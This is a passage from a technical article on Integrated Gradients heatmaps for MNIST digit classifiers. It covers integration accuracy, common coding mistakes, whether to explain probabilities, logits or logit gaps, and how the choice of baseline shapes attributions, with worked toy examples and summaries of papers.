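with a black baseline and both pixels white. Until α reaches 0.3, the score rises only because of pixel 1. After that, pixel 1 has no further effect and pixel 2 takes over. The score rises at a rate of 1 the whole way, from 0 to 1, and the exact attributions are 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint rule gives the following results.

| Steps | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum | Completeness gap |
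|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

With one step, pixel 1 is blank in the heatmap, and with two steps the pixels look equally important. The check passes both times. In a digit, something similar can happen when the network's response to one part of a stroke saturates just as another part begins to affect the output, or when the maximum in a pooling window moves to another position.

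Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much this matters in practice by comparing approximate attributions with exact ones, which they could compute for their three CIFAR-10 networks. They chose the number of steps as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, increasing it until the attributions added up to about the right total. The approximate attributions still differed from the exact ones by 25%, 24% and 45% on average.

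They then counted how many steps it took to bring the attributions themselves within 5% of the exact values. Occasionally, five steps gave an excellent result while four or six gave a poor one, so they required the attributions to stay within 5% with one to five more steps.

| Network | Left-hand sum | Right-hand sum | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 |
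| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that required more than 1,000 steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule, although in every network it was less accurate than both one-sided sums for some images. They did not test Gauss–Legendre. For small networks, they recommend computing the exact attributions, which took at most a few seconds for many of those they considered. Their exact method should work for the logits of Seldon's MNIST network, which contains only layer types the method handles.

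Without exact values, the next best check is to double the number of steps and see whether the heatmap changes. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, does this systematically and reports the completeness gap together with the correlation between the attributions at m and 2m steps. Each measure can miss errors that the other detects. If every attribution were 20% too small, the correlation would be perfect, but the gap would show the error. In the two-pixel example, the gap is always zero, but the attributions change visibly between two and four steps.

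### Mistakes in the code

Even if the integral is accurate, the heatmap can explain the wrong thing, most often because the target class or the baseline is wrong. The completeness gap detects neither mistake, because completeness holds for any class and any baseline.

The target can be either the true class or the predicted one. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* documentation allows both, and they differ only when the network is wrong. At an accuracy of 98.75%, that is 125 of the 10,000 test digits, and these are often the ones people most want to understand. Captum's CIFAR-10 tutorial shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In its example, the network classifies a photograph of a plane as a ship with a probability of 0.67. The code passes the true label as the target, so the heatmap explains the score for "plane", but the line printed with the pictures reads "Predicted: ship". Passing a single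 number, such as 7, for a whole set of digits is also a mistake, because Seldon's library then explains the score for 7 in every image, including the images of other digits.

An all-zeros baseline is no longer black if normalization shifts the pixel values. Captum's tutorial subtracts 0.5 from every pixel value and divides by 0.5, which changes the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. Black becomes −1, so the tutorial's all-zeros baseline is a mid-grey image. With the same setup on MNIST, each black pixel in the margin would differ from the baseline by −1 and could receive a nonzero attribution, while a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke might receive zero. Applying the same normalization to a black image gives a black baseline, with −1 at every pixel. Seldon's notebook avoids this problem because it divides pixel values by 255, which leaves black at 0.

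If dropout is left on, each image on the path passes through the network with a different random selection of values set to zero, so the gradients do not belong to a single function and the proof of completeness no longer applies. Keras, the interface Seldon uses to build its network, turns dropout off by default outside training. In PyTorch, the programmer has to switch the network to evaluation mode, as Captum's tutorial does. An easy way to check is to compute the same heatmap twice. The two will differ if dropout is on and should be identical, apart from rounding, if it is off.

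A mismatch of units is easier to catch. *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), a tutorial on the Keras website, builds the path from pixels between 0 and 255, then converts the images to the range from −1 to 1 that its network was trained on. The code computes the gradients with respect to the converted pixels but multiplies them by the difference between the original ones. One unit on the converted scale equals 127.5 units on the original scale, so all the attributions are 127.5 times too large. Their relative sizes are correct, but their sum is far from the change in the score. A completeness check would have exposed the error, but the tutorial doesn't include one.

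## Which output should be explained: the probability, the logit or the gap between two digits?

Seldon's notebook explains a softmax probability. Removing the network's final softmax gives a heatmap of the logit instead, and subtracting one digit's logit from another's gives a heatmap of the gap between them. Completeness holds for all three scores, but their heatmaps can look quite different.

### The probability rises early

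Suppose that the correct digit's logit rises evenly from 0 to 20 along the path from the black image to the digit image, while the other nine logits stay at 0.

| α | Logit | Probability | Share of the logit's rise so far | Share of the probability's rise so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.451 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.858 | 20% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.978 | 30% | 98% |
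| 1 | 20 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |

A heatmap of this probability comes almost entirely from gradients in the first third of the path, whereas all parts of the path contribute equally to a heatmap of the logit.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the heatmap whenever different pixels matter at different brightnesses. Take the earlier network, where pixel 1 drives the score until α = 0.3 and pixel 2 drives it afterwards, and suppose the rising logit is 20 times the network's output. The logit attributions are then 6 for pixel 1 and 14 for pixel 2, but the probability attributions are 0.878 and 0.022. Pixel 2 raised the logit more than twice as much as pixel 1 did, yet it gets only about 2% of the probability attribution, because the network was nearly certain before pixel 2 had any effect.

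The early rise also makes the integral harder to approximate. With ten steps, the right-hand sum for the probability in the table totals 0.79, but the correct total is 0.90. For the logit, a single step gives the exact total.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents a related method called DeepLIFT, raises another objection to explaining the probability. In its example, a network adds two inputs and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, a two-class version of the softmax. With both inputs at 0, the probability is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the other is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and the first input gets the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each gets 0.25. The first input contributes twice as much to the logit as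 before, but its attribution is halved. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers here, so attributions in the probability heatmaps of two different digits are hard to compare.

### Why a pixel's ten probability attributions cancel

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the gradient passes through the softmax. For digit c and pixel i, their result amounts to

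∂p(c)/∂xᵢ = p(c) × [∂z(c)/∂xᵢ − Σₖ p(k) × ∂z(k)/∂xᵢ],

where the sum runs over all ten digits k. It is an average of the ten logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. Brightening a pixel therefore raises the probability of a 9 only if it raises the logit for 9 by more than this average. When p(9) is close to 1, the average is almost the same as the gradient of the 9's own logit, so the bracket is close to zero. This is why the probability saturates.

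*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM's probability heatmap is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. With Integrated Gradients, the weights change from step to step, so the ten finished logit heatmaps are generally not enough to compute the probability heatmap.

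The ten probabilities always sum to 1, so a pixel's ten probability gradients sum to zero at every step, and so do its ten attributions. If a pixel has an attribution of 0.30 for the 9, its attributions for the other nine digits must sum to −0.30. Logits have no such constraint, so a pixel can have a positive attribution for all ten digits.

### Logits that the predictions do not determine

Adding the same amount g to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the probability formula by exp(g), which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g can therefore be any function of the pixels, so two networks can give identical probabilities for every possible image and still have completely different logit gradients. In Integrated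 Gradients, adding g to the logits adds the heatmap of g to each of the ten logit heatmaps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a convolutional network so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This radically changes Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the logits, while the probabilities and their heatmaps stay the same.

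This could also happen without tampering. Training usually minimises a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so the loss does not determine the part that all ten logits share. Lerma and Lucas argue that two training runs could therefore produce networks with matching probabilities and very different logit heatmaps. They show that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look structured because the logits also reflect, unintentionally, how typical an image is of its class. In their experiments on small colour photographs, training a network's logits to reflect this better made its gradients more structured, and training them to reflect it worse made the gradients less structured. If they are right, a logit heatmap of a 9 may partly show what makes the image look like a typical 9 rather than what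 distinguishes it from a 4.

Researchers disagree about whether Integrated Gradients should explain the probability or the logit. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities, because the method also collects gradients from the part of the path before saturation. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients performed better when they explained logits. Both choices have drawbacks. The probability gets most of its attribution from a short stretch of the path, and the logit contains a part that has no effect on the prediction.

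### The gap between two digits

The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Anything added to all ten logits cancels in z(9) − z(4). The difference also equals ln(p(9)/p(4)), the logarithm of the odds of a 9 against a 4, so the probabilities determine it. Unlike a probability, it has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after p(9) is close to 1.

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the heatmap of the gap z(9) − z(4) is the heatmap of z(9) minus the heatmap of z(4), provided that both use the same baseline and steps.

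An invented model with two pixels shows what the subtraction does. Pixel A lies on the vertical stem, which a 9 shares with a 4. Pixel B lies on the stroke that closes the top of a 9 and is missing in an open 4. The logits are

z(9) = 2A + 3B and z(4) = 2A − B + 1.

For a 9, both pixels are white, so A = B = 1, and the baseline is black. The logits are z(9) = 0 and z(4) = 1 at the baseline, and z(9) = 5 and z(4) = 2 at the digit. Since both logits are linear, each attribution is the pixel's weight times its brightness. With only these two digits, the softmax probability of a 9 rises from 0.269 to 0.953.

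| Target score | Score at baseline | Score at the 9 | Attribution of A (stem) | Attribution of B (top) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z(9) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| z(4) | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| z(9) − z(4) | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| p(9) | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0 | 0.684 |

The logit heatmap for 9 gives the stem 2 out of 5. This is correct for the logit, but the stem raises the logit for 4 by the same amount, so it doesn't help distinguish the two digits. In the heatmap of the gap between the two logits, the stem gets 0 and the closed top gets 4, of which 3 comes from raising the logit for 9 and 1 from lowering the logit for 4. The probability heatmap also gives the stem 0, because with only two digits, p(9) depends only on the gap.

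Adding 10A to both logits would leave every prediction of this model unchanged. The attributions for z(9) would become 12 for the stem and 3 for the top, so the stem would appear to be the main reason for the 9. The stem's attribution would still be 0 for both the gap and the probability.

The stem gets zero only in the comparison with a 4. Suppose the model also has a logit for 3, a digit without a stem, and let z(3) = B − A. The heatmap of z(9) − z(3) gives the stem a value of 3 and the top a value of 2. To compare a digit with all the others at once, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the average contribution over all classes. They designed this correction for DeepLIFT, but it works equally well for integrated gradients. The average attribution over the three digits is 1 for each pixel, so subtracting it from the attributions for the 9 leaves 1 for the stem and 2 for the top.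 This also removes anything that all the logits share, because the average includes it.

### Networks without bias terms

Using logits or their differences removes the saturation caused by the softmax, but a logit's gradient can still vary along the path because the network's layers contain constants called bias terms. The formula for integrated gradients is simpler for a network without them.

Suppose every pixel of a digit is multiplied by some α above zero. Without bias terms, each weighted sum in the first layer is also multiplied by α. ReLU keeps that factor, since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), and so does max-pooling, because the largest of four numbers remains the largest when all four are multiplied by α. The same thing happens in each later layer, so every logit satisfies

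z(αx) = α z(x).

Now brighten pixel i of the original digit by a small δ. In the dimmed copy, the pixel brightens by αδ, so the left side changes by αδ times the gradient at the dimmed digit. The right side changes by αδ times the gradient at the original digit. The two gradients must therefore be equal. Every image on the path from black to the digit has the same gradient, so the average is simply the gradient at the digit, and

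IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂z(x)/∂xᵢ.

For such a network, gradient × input exactly equals Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and it needs one backward pass instead of 50. The equality also holds for the gap between two logits. Bias terms in the last layer don't affect it, because they shift a logit without changing its gradient.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this for a broad class of networks and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained three networks with and without bias terms and measured how far gradient × input was from a numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

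| Network | Top-5 accuracy with bias terms | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between the two methods with bias terms | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without bias terms come from approximating the integral. The large differences show that gradient × input is a poor substitute for Integrated Gradients in ordinary photograph classifiers, even when the target is a logit.

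Removing the bias terms reduced accuracy only slightly here, but Hesse and colleagues advise testing this for each network. A network without bias terms always gives a black image ten logits of zero, so every digit has a probability of 0.1. It also predicts the same digit for an image and every dimmed copy of it. Seldon's network would lose only 362 of its 412,778 trained parameters, but it would need retraining.

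The result applies only to a baseline of zeros, which on MNIST is mid-grey if the pixels range from −1 to 1. It also doesn't cover probabilities, because softmax probabilities don't scale in proportion to the logits. For example, the logits in the first table of this section could come from a network without bias terms, but its probability still saturates.

### Does saturation occur on MNIST?

Two studies seem to disagree about saturation on MNIST. Shrikumar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were about equally good at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, and inferred that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. Raskutti and colleagues blame vanishing gradients for their nearly blank saliency maps. Gradient × input also went blank on the same digits, but Integrated Gradients did not.

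The two studies probably explained different outputs. Shrikumar and colleagues ranked pixels by the difference between each pixel's scores for the two digits, and used log-odds, the gap between two logits, to measure the effect of erasing them. They recommend explaining logits for DeepLIFT but do not say which output they used for the gradient methods. If they used logits there too, softmax saturation could not have affected their ranking.

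Raskutti and colleagues do not say which output they explained, but their description of the experiment suggests the probability. They attribute the blank maps to saturated activations in the final layer, and the maps went blank on digits that the network classified with confidence. They also chose the ten zeros for their extreme probabilities, five with the highest probability of the correct digit and five with the lowest. A softmax saturates most on the five highest.

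Both findings can be true of the same network. In the first table of this section, the logit is still rising at a rate of 20 when the digit reaches full brightness, but the probability is rising at about 0.0000004, roughly 50 million times more slowly. A saliency map would therefore be clearly visible for the logit but blank for the probability.

Most plausibly, softmax probabilities saturate on confidently classified digits, while logits saturate much less. Ancona and colleagues offer some independent support. In one of their MNIST networks, gradient × input matched the effect of removing single pixels more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. They take this as a sign that the gradient at the input is close to the average gradient.

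The evidence that logits rarely saturate is weaker than the evidence about probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues compared rankings, which do not depend on the overall size of the gradients, so their test would not detect uniformly tiny gradients. Two different heatmaps can also do equally well on such a test. Applying both methods to both outputs, using the same network and digits, would settle the question.

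## How does the baseline change the heatmap?

The baseline in Integrated Gradients can be any image, and it affects the attributions in two ways. It determines the difference xᵢ − x'ᵢ that multiplies each pixel's average gradient, and the path along which the method averages the gradients. A black baseline and a grey one can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same digit, network and target score, even when both are computed exactly.

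### Two demands on a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues ask that the network give the baseline a score near zero and that the baseline convey "a complete absence of signal". If the baseline's score is near zero, the attributions add up to roughly the input's score, so a reader can treat the heatmap as a division of that score. The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to meet. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope almost invisibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, but a heatmap computed with that image as the baseline could contain artefacts of the altered photograph.

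No baseline image can have a probability near zero for every MNIST digit, because the ten probabilities sum to 1 and at least one of them must be 0.1 or more. Suppose a network gives a black image a probability of 0.55 for the digit 1 and 0.05 for each of the other nine (invented numbers). If it then classifies a 1 and a 7 with a probability of 0.99 each, the attributions sum to 0.44 for the 1 but to 0.94 for the 7. The heatmap of the 1 leaves out the 0.55 that the black image already had, which is more than half of the probability.

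Sundararajan and colleagues say that a black image meets the requirement of a near-zero output for image models, but their example is a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes, whose probabilities average only 0.001. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the requirement is wrong and that softmax hides the mistake by pushing the probabilities of unlikely classes towards zero. Their counterexample is a network that draws boxes around objects. It still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and it is hard to find an image that brings a box's coordinates to zero. They would choose the baseline from the input alone and read the attributions as explaining the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

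Ancona and colleagues note that an all-zero input often gives logits near zero, even when the network has bias terms. But a single logit of zero has no particular meaning, for the reason given in the previous section, while a zero gap between two logits means that the two digits are equally probable. Printing the baseline's score beside the heatmap takes one extra forward pass, whichever score the heatmap explains.

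A black image meets the second demand in that it contains no pen strokes. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an image of random noise also lacks signal, although black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels are also features of an image and call the zero baseline "often pathological". They add that the path from it begins outside the training data, where nothing has constrained the network's gradients. This applies to MNIST too, because a black image is not a digit. The faintest copies of a digit also look unlike anything in the training set, and the predicted probability often rises most there.

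### A 4 has a gap

As in the four-pixel example, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, because the pixel does not change along the path. MNIST digits fit in a box of 20 × 20 pixels, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels are black margin and get zero. This does no harm in the margin, but some black pixels inside the box help define the digit, and they get zero too.

The two-pixel model from the previous section shows the problem. Pixel A lies on the stem that a 4 and a 9 share, pixel B lies where a 9 closes at the top, and the logits are z(9) = 2A + 3B and z(4) = 2A − B + 1. An open 4 has A = 1 and B = 0. The gap between the logits,

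z(4) − z(9) = 1 − 4B,

is 1 for this image. It depends only on B, so the empty top is the only feature of the image that can matter for choosing a 4 over a 9. The table gives the attributions from three baselines, worked out by hand.

| Baseline | z(4) − z(9) at the baseline | Attributions for z(4) − z(9) | Attributions for z(4) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (A = B = 0) | 1 | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 0 |
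| Mid-grey (A = B = 0.5) | −1 | A: 0, B: 2 | A: 1, B: 0.5 |
| White (A = B = 1) | −3 | A: 0, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 1 |

With a black baseline, the gap between the logits is 1 at both ends of the path, so there is no change to attribute and the heatmap is blank. With a white baseline, the gap rises from −3 to 1, and the empty top receives the entire increase of 4. Completeness holds in every row. In the black row, the model's lead for the digit 4 comes from the constant in z(4), and the absence of ink at the top only preserves that lead.

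A white baseline has the opposite weakness. The stem of the 4 is white in both the baseline and the image, so it gets zero in the heatmap, although it accounts for the whole rise of 2 in z(4) when the baseline is black.

### The highlighted centre of a 0

Ancona and colleagues reported an example of this with real digits. They trained a network with two convolutional layers, max-pooling and two dense layers, using sigmoid activations instead of the more common ReLU. It classified 98.6% of the test digits correctly. For an image of a 0, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle. A second method, which replaces one pixel at a time with the baseline value and records the change in the score, did not give high attributions there.

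A black baseline could not produce this heatmap, because the pixels in the hole are black and would get zero attribution. Ancona and colleagues scaled MNIST so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, and used a baseline of zero, which is mid-grey on that scale. A black pixel differs from this baseline by −1. If brightening the hole lowers the score for 0, the gradient there is negative, and multiplying it by −1 gives a positive attribution.

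Ancona and colleagues warn that judging heatmaps by eye favours methods that match people's expectations, so they tested the two heatmaps by removing pixels. Here, people may prefer the heatmap that highlights the hole, because they recognise a 0 partly by its empty centre. The choice of zero also affected the test, because removing a pixel from the hole meant painting it grey.

The same scaling affects gradient × input, which can give black pixels large attributions when they are stored as −1. The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between the 0 from Ancona and colleagues and the heatmaps in Seldon's notebook, which use a black baseline. The different baselines alone could make it look as if one network uses the background and the other does not.

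### The same digits on a shifted scale

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, isolated the effect of scaling by building two networks that behave identically. The first takes MNIST pixels between 0 and 1. The second takes the same pixels minus 1, so black is −1 and white is 0. Both have the same weights, and only the constants in the first layer differ. If a unit in the first network computes w·x + b, the matching unit in the second uses the constant b − w·m, where m is the shift. It then computes

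w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

so the shift cancels. With invented numbers, a weight of 2, a pixel of 0.75 and a constant of 0.1 give 1.6. After the shift, the pixel is −0.25 and the constant is 2.1, which gives 1.6 again. Every later layer receives the same numbers, the gradients agree, and both networks classify 98.3% of digits correctly. The paper introduces the experiment as one on a convolutional network, but the network it describes is fully connected, with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units.

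The two networks had identical saliency maps but different gradient × input heatmaps. Their Integrated Gradients heatmaps matched or differed depending on the baseline. When Kindermans and colleagues used an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, the heatmaps matched, because that image is black on both scales. When they used an image of zeros, the heatmaps differed, because zero is black on the first scale and white on the second.

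This experiment gives good reason to specify which image "baseline = 0" refers to. It is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients, because shifting the baseline together with the digit leaves every difference xᵢ − x'ᵢ and every gradient on the path unchanged.

Kindermans and colleagues made the black baseline fail too by adding a picture, instead of a single number, to every image. When they added a checkerboard, its squares appeared in a digit's heatmap with both the black and the zero baseline. They also drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make gradient × input produce it for one chosen digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Integrated Gradients showed the cat too, with both baselines. Both baselines are uniform, but the shifted black image contains the checkerboard or the cat, and this difference enters the attributions. Using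 the shifted black image as the baseline restores the original heatmap.

This trick is more limited in convolutional networks. A fully connected unit can cancel any picture with its own constant, but a convolutional filter uses the same constant at every position, so it can cancel a uniform shift but not a picture of a cat. Cancelling the cat would take an extra step that subtracts the picture before the first layer. Many networks, including Seldon's, also pad the image border with zeros, and after a uniform shift that padding would have to be −1.

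### What does "missing" mean for a pixel?

Choosing a baseline means assuming what a pixel looks like when its information is missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several baselines on photographs. For a digit, a baseline's effect on the heatmap depends mostly on xᵢ − x'ᵢ, the difference between each pixel's value and its baseline value.

A black baseline represents a missing pixel as no ink, and a white baseline represents it as full ink. With a white baseline, fully bright stroke pixels get zero attribution because they match the baseline, so the heatmap shows only the background and the grey edges of the strokes.

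**Maximum distance.** This baseline replaces each pixel with black or white, whichever is farther from its value. An MNIST digit becomes roughly the same digit in black on white. Every pixel differs from the baseline by at least half of the brightness range, so none gets zero attribution merely because it matches the baseline. According to the article, such an image does not represent missing information, because it contains so much of the original. On MNIST, it keeps the digit's whole outline. Halfway along the path, every pixel that was fully black or white is exactly mid-grey, so the digit nearly vanishes and then reappears with its colours reversed.

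With a **blurred** baseline, "missing" means lacking fine detail. According to the article, blurring favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, which is easy to see in thick pen strokes. The table shows a row of five pixels blurred by replacing each with the average of itself and its two neighbours, assuming black beyond the ends.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
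| Thin stroke | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Thick stroke | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Difference | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

With a blurred copy of the digit as the baseline, the middle of a thick stroke gets no attribution because its pixels have the same value in both images. Black pixels beside a stroke can get some because the blur spreads ink onto them, and a strong blur would also spread ink into the hole of a 0. A slightly blurred digit is still legible, so the network may give it nearly the same score as the original, leaving little difference in score to divide among the pixels.

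A **uniform noise** baseline gives each pixel a random brightness between black and white, as if nothing were known about it. Pixels whose baseline happens to be close to their value in the digit image get almost no attribution, so a single heatmap depends partly on the random draw. Averaging the heatmaps from many draws evens out this randomness. A black pixel then differs from its baseline by −0.5 on average, much as it does with a mid-grey baseline.

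The **Gaussian noise** baseline adds random noise to the digit, restricted to valid brightness values. With weak noise, the baseline is a grainy copy of the digit, so the network probably still recognises it, and the attributions sum to nearly zero. As the noise gets stronger, the baseline approaches uniform noise.

### Averaging over training images

The training set offers another definition of missing: if a pixel's value is unknown, it could be whatever it is in some other digit. *Expected gradients*, a method from Erion and colleagues, draws baselines from the training images and averages the attributions. Its formula is

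EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ],

where E stands for the average over random training images x' and random values of α between 0 and 1. In practice, software draws k pairs of an image and an α, computes one gradient for each pair and averages the k products. The article uses 500 pairs per photograph. It notes that this sum approaches its final value more slowly than ordinary Integrated Gradients does with the same number of gradients, since it has to average over images as well as over the path.

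If the attributions are averaged over baselines drawn from the training images, they sum to F(x) minus the average score over those images. About a tenth of MNIST images are sevens, so an accurate network's average probability for 7 is about 0.1, and the attributions of a confidently recognised 7 sum to about 0.9.

With this baseline, a margin pixel that is black in every training image always has a difference of zero, so its attribution is zero. A pixel in the hole of a 0 can get a nonzero attribution, because other digits, such as many 1s, have ink there. In the two-pixel model, suppose that half of the training images are the open 4 and half are a 9 with A = B = 1. For the 4, the attribution of B to z(4) − z(9) is 0 when the baseline is the open 4 and 4 when it is the 9, so the average is 2. The stem gets 0 with both baselines.

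Paths in expected gradients can still leave the training data. For example, the image halfway between a 4 and a 9 shows both digits overlaid, each at half brightness. For a linear score, averaging the heatmaps gives the same attributions as averaging the baselines first, but for a network it generally does not. The mean of all MNIST images is a grey smudge, and Sarpong and Commey point out that a mean image can be highly atypical even when it lies close to the data.

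*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for counting all baselines equally, regardless of their relevance to the image, and proposes weighting them for each input. Averaging also hides which comparison produced a pixel's attribution. For example, an attribution of 2 for the top of the 4 doesn't show that all of it came from the comparisons with nines.

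*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the correct class's logit fell. Baselines from the training images and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. The ranking is hard to trust because replacing a pixel also requires choosing a value to represent a missing pixel, and a baseline has an advantage when the test uses the same kind of value. The article names no best baseline, and its only digits come from deliberately altered versions of MNIST.

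### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers choose the baseline using the classes the network has to tell apart. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) look for an image on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. They regard such an image as neutral, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues also want the baseline to lie within the training data and be the closest such point to the input, so that the path crosses the boundary only once.

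In the two-pixel model, the boundary between a 4 and a 9 is at B = 0.25. The boundary point closest to the 4 is A = 1, B = 0.25, which is a 4 with a faint closing stroke. With that point as the baseline, B gets an attribution of 1 and A gets 0. These add up to the full value of z(4) − z(9), because that difference is zero at the baseline.

Morasso and colleagues' algorithm finds boundary points by starting at an example and moving it towards random examples of the opposite class, with smaller steps as the probability nears 0.5. They tested it on three invented datasets with two or three features and on 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. In two dimensions, the points matched the boundary found by an exact method. Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline gave only positive attributions, while a more distant baseline gave both signs. Morasso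 and colleagues count the all-positive attributions as an advantage, but they are largely a result of the geometry. The shortest route from the boundary runs in the direction of the gradient, so each pixel's change has the same sign as its gradient and their product cannot be negative. Such a heatmap would tend to hide pixels that count against the digit.

Searching for the nearest boundary point also resembles searching for an adversarial example, which Sundararajan and colleagues warn against using as a baseline. Requiring the point to stay within the data is meant to prevent the search from finding one, but simulated images with two classes are an easy test of that requirement. Digits have ten classes, so the user would also have to choose a boundary.

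Two papers on medical images take their baseline from the opposite class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a classifier of tissue slides by comparing patches from a tumour slide with patches from healthy ones. It rejects the mean of the dataset because the mean favours the more common class, and random patches because some come from the same class as the input. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), the ideal baseline is the same patient's image without the disease. If that image were perfect, only diseased pixels would differ from the baseline, so only they could get an attribution. The paper uses generative models to approximate this image and proves that a closer approximation lowers an upper limit on the error. In its tests, quality was highest with the true healthy image, lower with each of the two generated versions in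 turn, and lowest with an all-zero baseline. For a 4, the equivalent baseline would be the same 4 with its top closed.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, take their baselines from the straight-line path itself. Starting from black, these are dimmed copies of the digit. A baseline at α = s leaves only the part of the path from s to 1, so the gradient at a given α counts only for baselines that lie before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, that is a share α of them, and the average over all baselines is

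PSᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ dα.

This requires no more gradient computations than ordinary Integrated Gradients. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average score along the path. Each attribution keeps the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ), so with a black starting image every black pixel still gets zero attribution.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that random noise in the gradients causes only a third as much variance in these attributions. They confirmed this with 1,000 trials on each of three functions of three variables, finding variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. However, the weight α also shrinks the attributions. For a linear function, it halves them but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to about 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. Early saturation makes this worse. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2,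 the attribution drops from 1 to 0.25. A digit's probability often rises near the start of the path, where the method gives the least weight.

Cui and Fan tested their approach on 1,194 photographs for an object detector and 5,000 for a classifier, but they computed attributions for a network's internal features instead of pixels. They judge a method by how closely its attributions add up to the change in the output. For the detector's class probabilities, the error was 0.0286 with features from a late part of the network, 0.2711 with earlier features, and 0.9834 for a method that uses a single gradient. All of their own attributions start from a black image. Completeness holds for every baseline, so their test measures how accurately they computed the integral and cannot show whether black is a better baseline than white.

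Neither these experiments nor those of Morasso and colleagues and Kamalov and colleagues used digits, so the newer proposals remain untested on MNIST.

### Is blindness to the baseline colour a fault?

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline's colour, which looks like a fault. In a photograph of a killer whale, for example, a black baseline gives the black parts of the whale no credit. The article also describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

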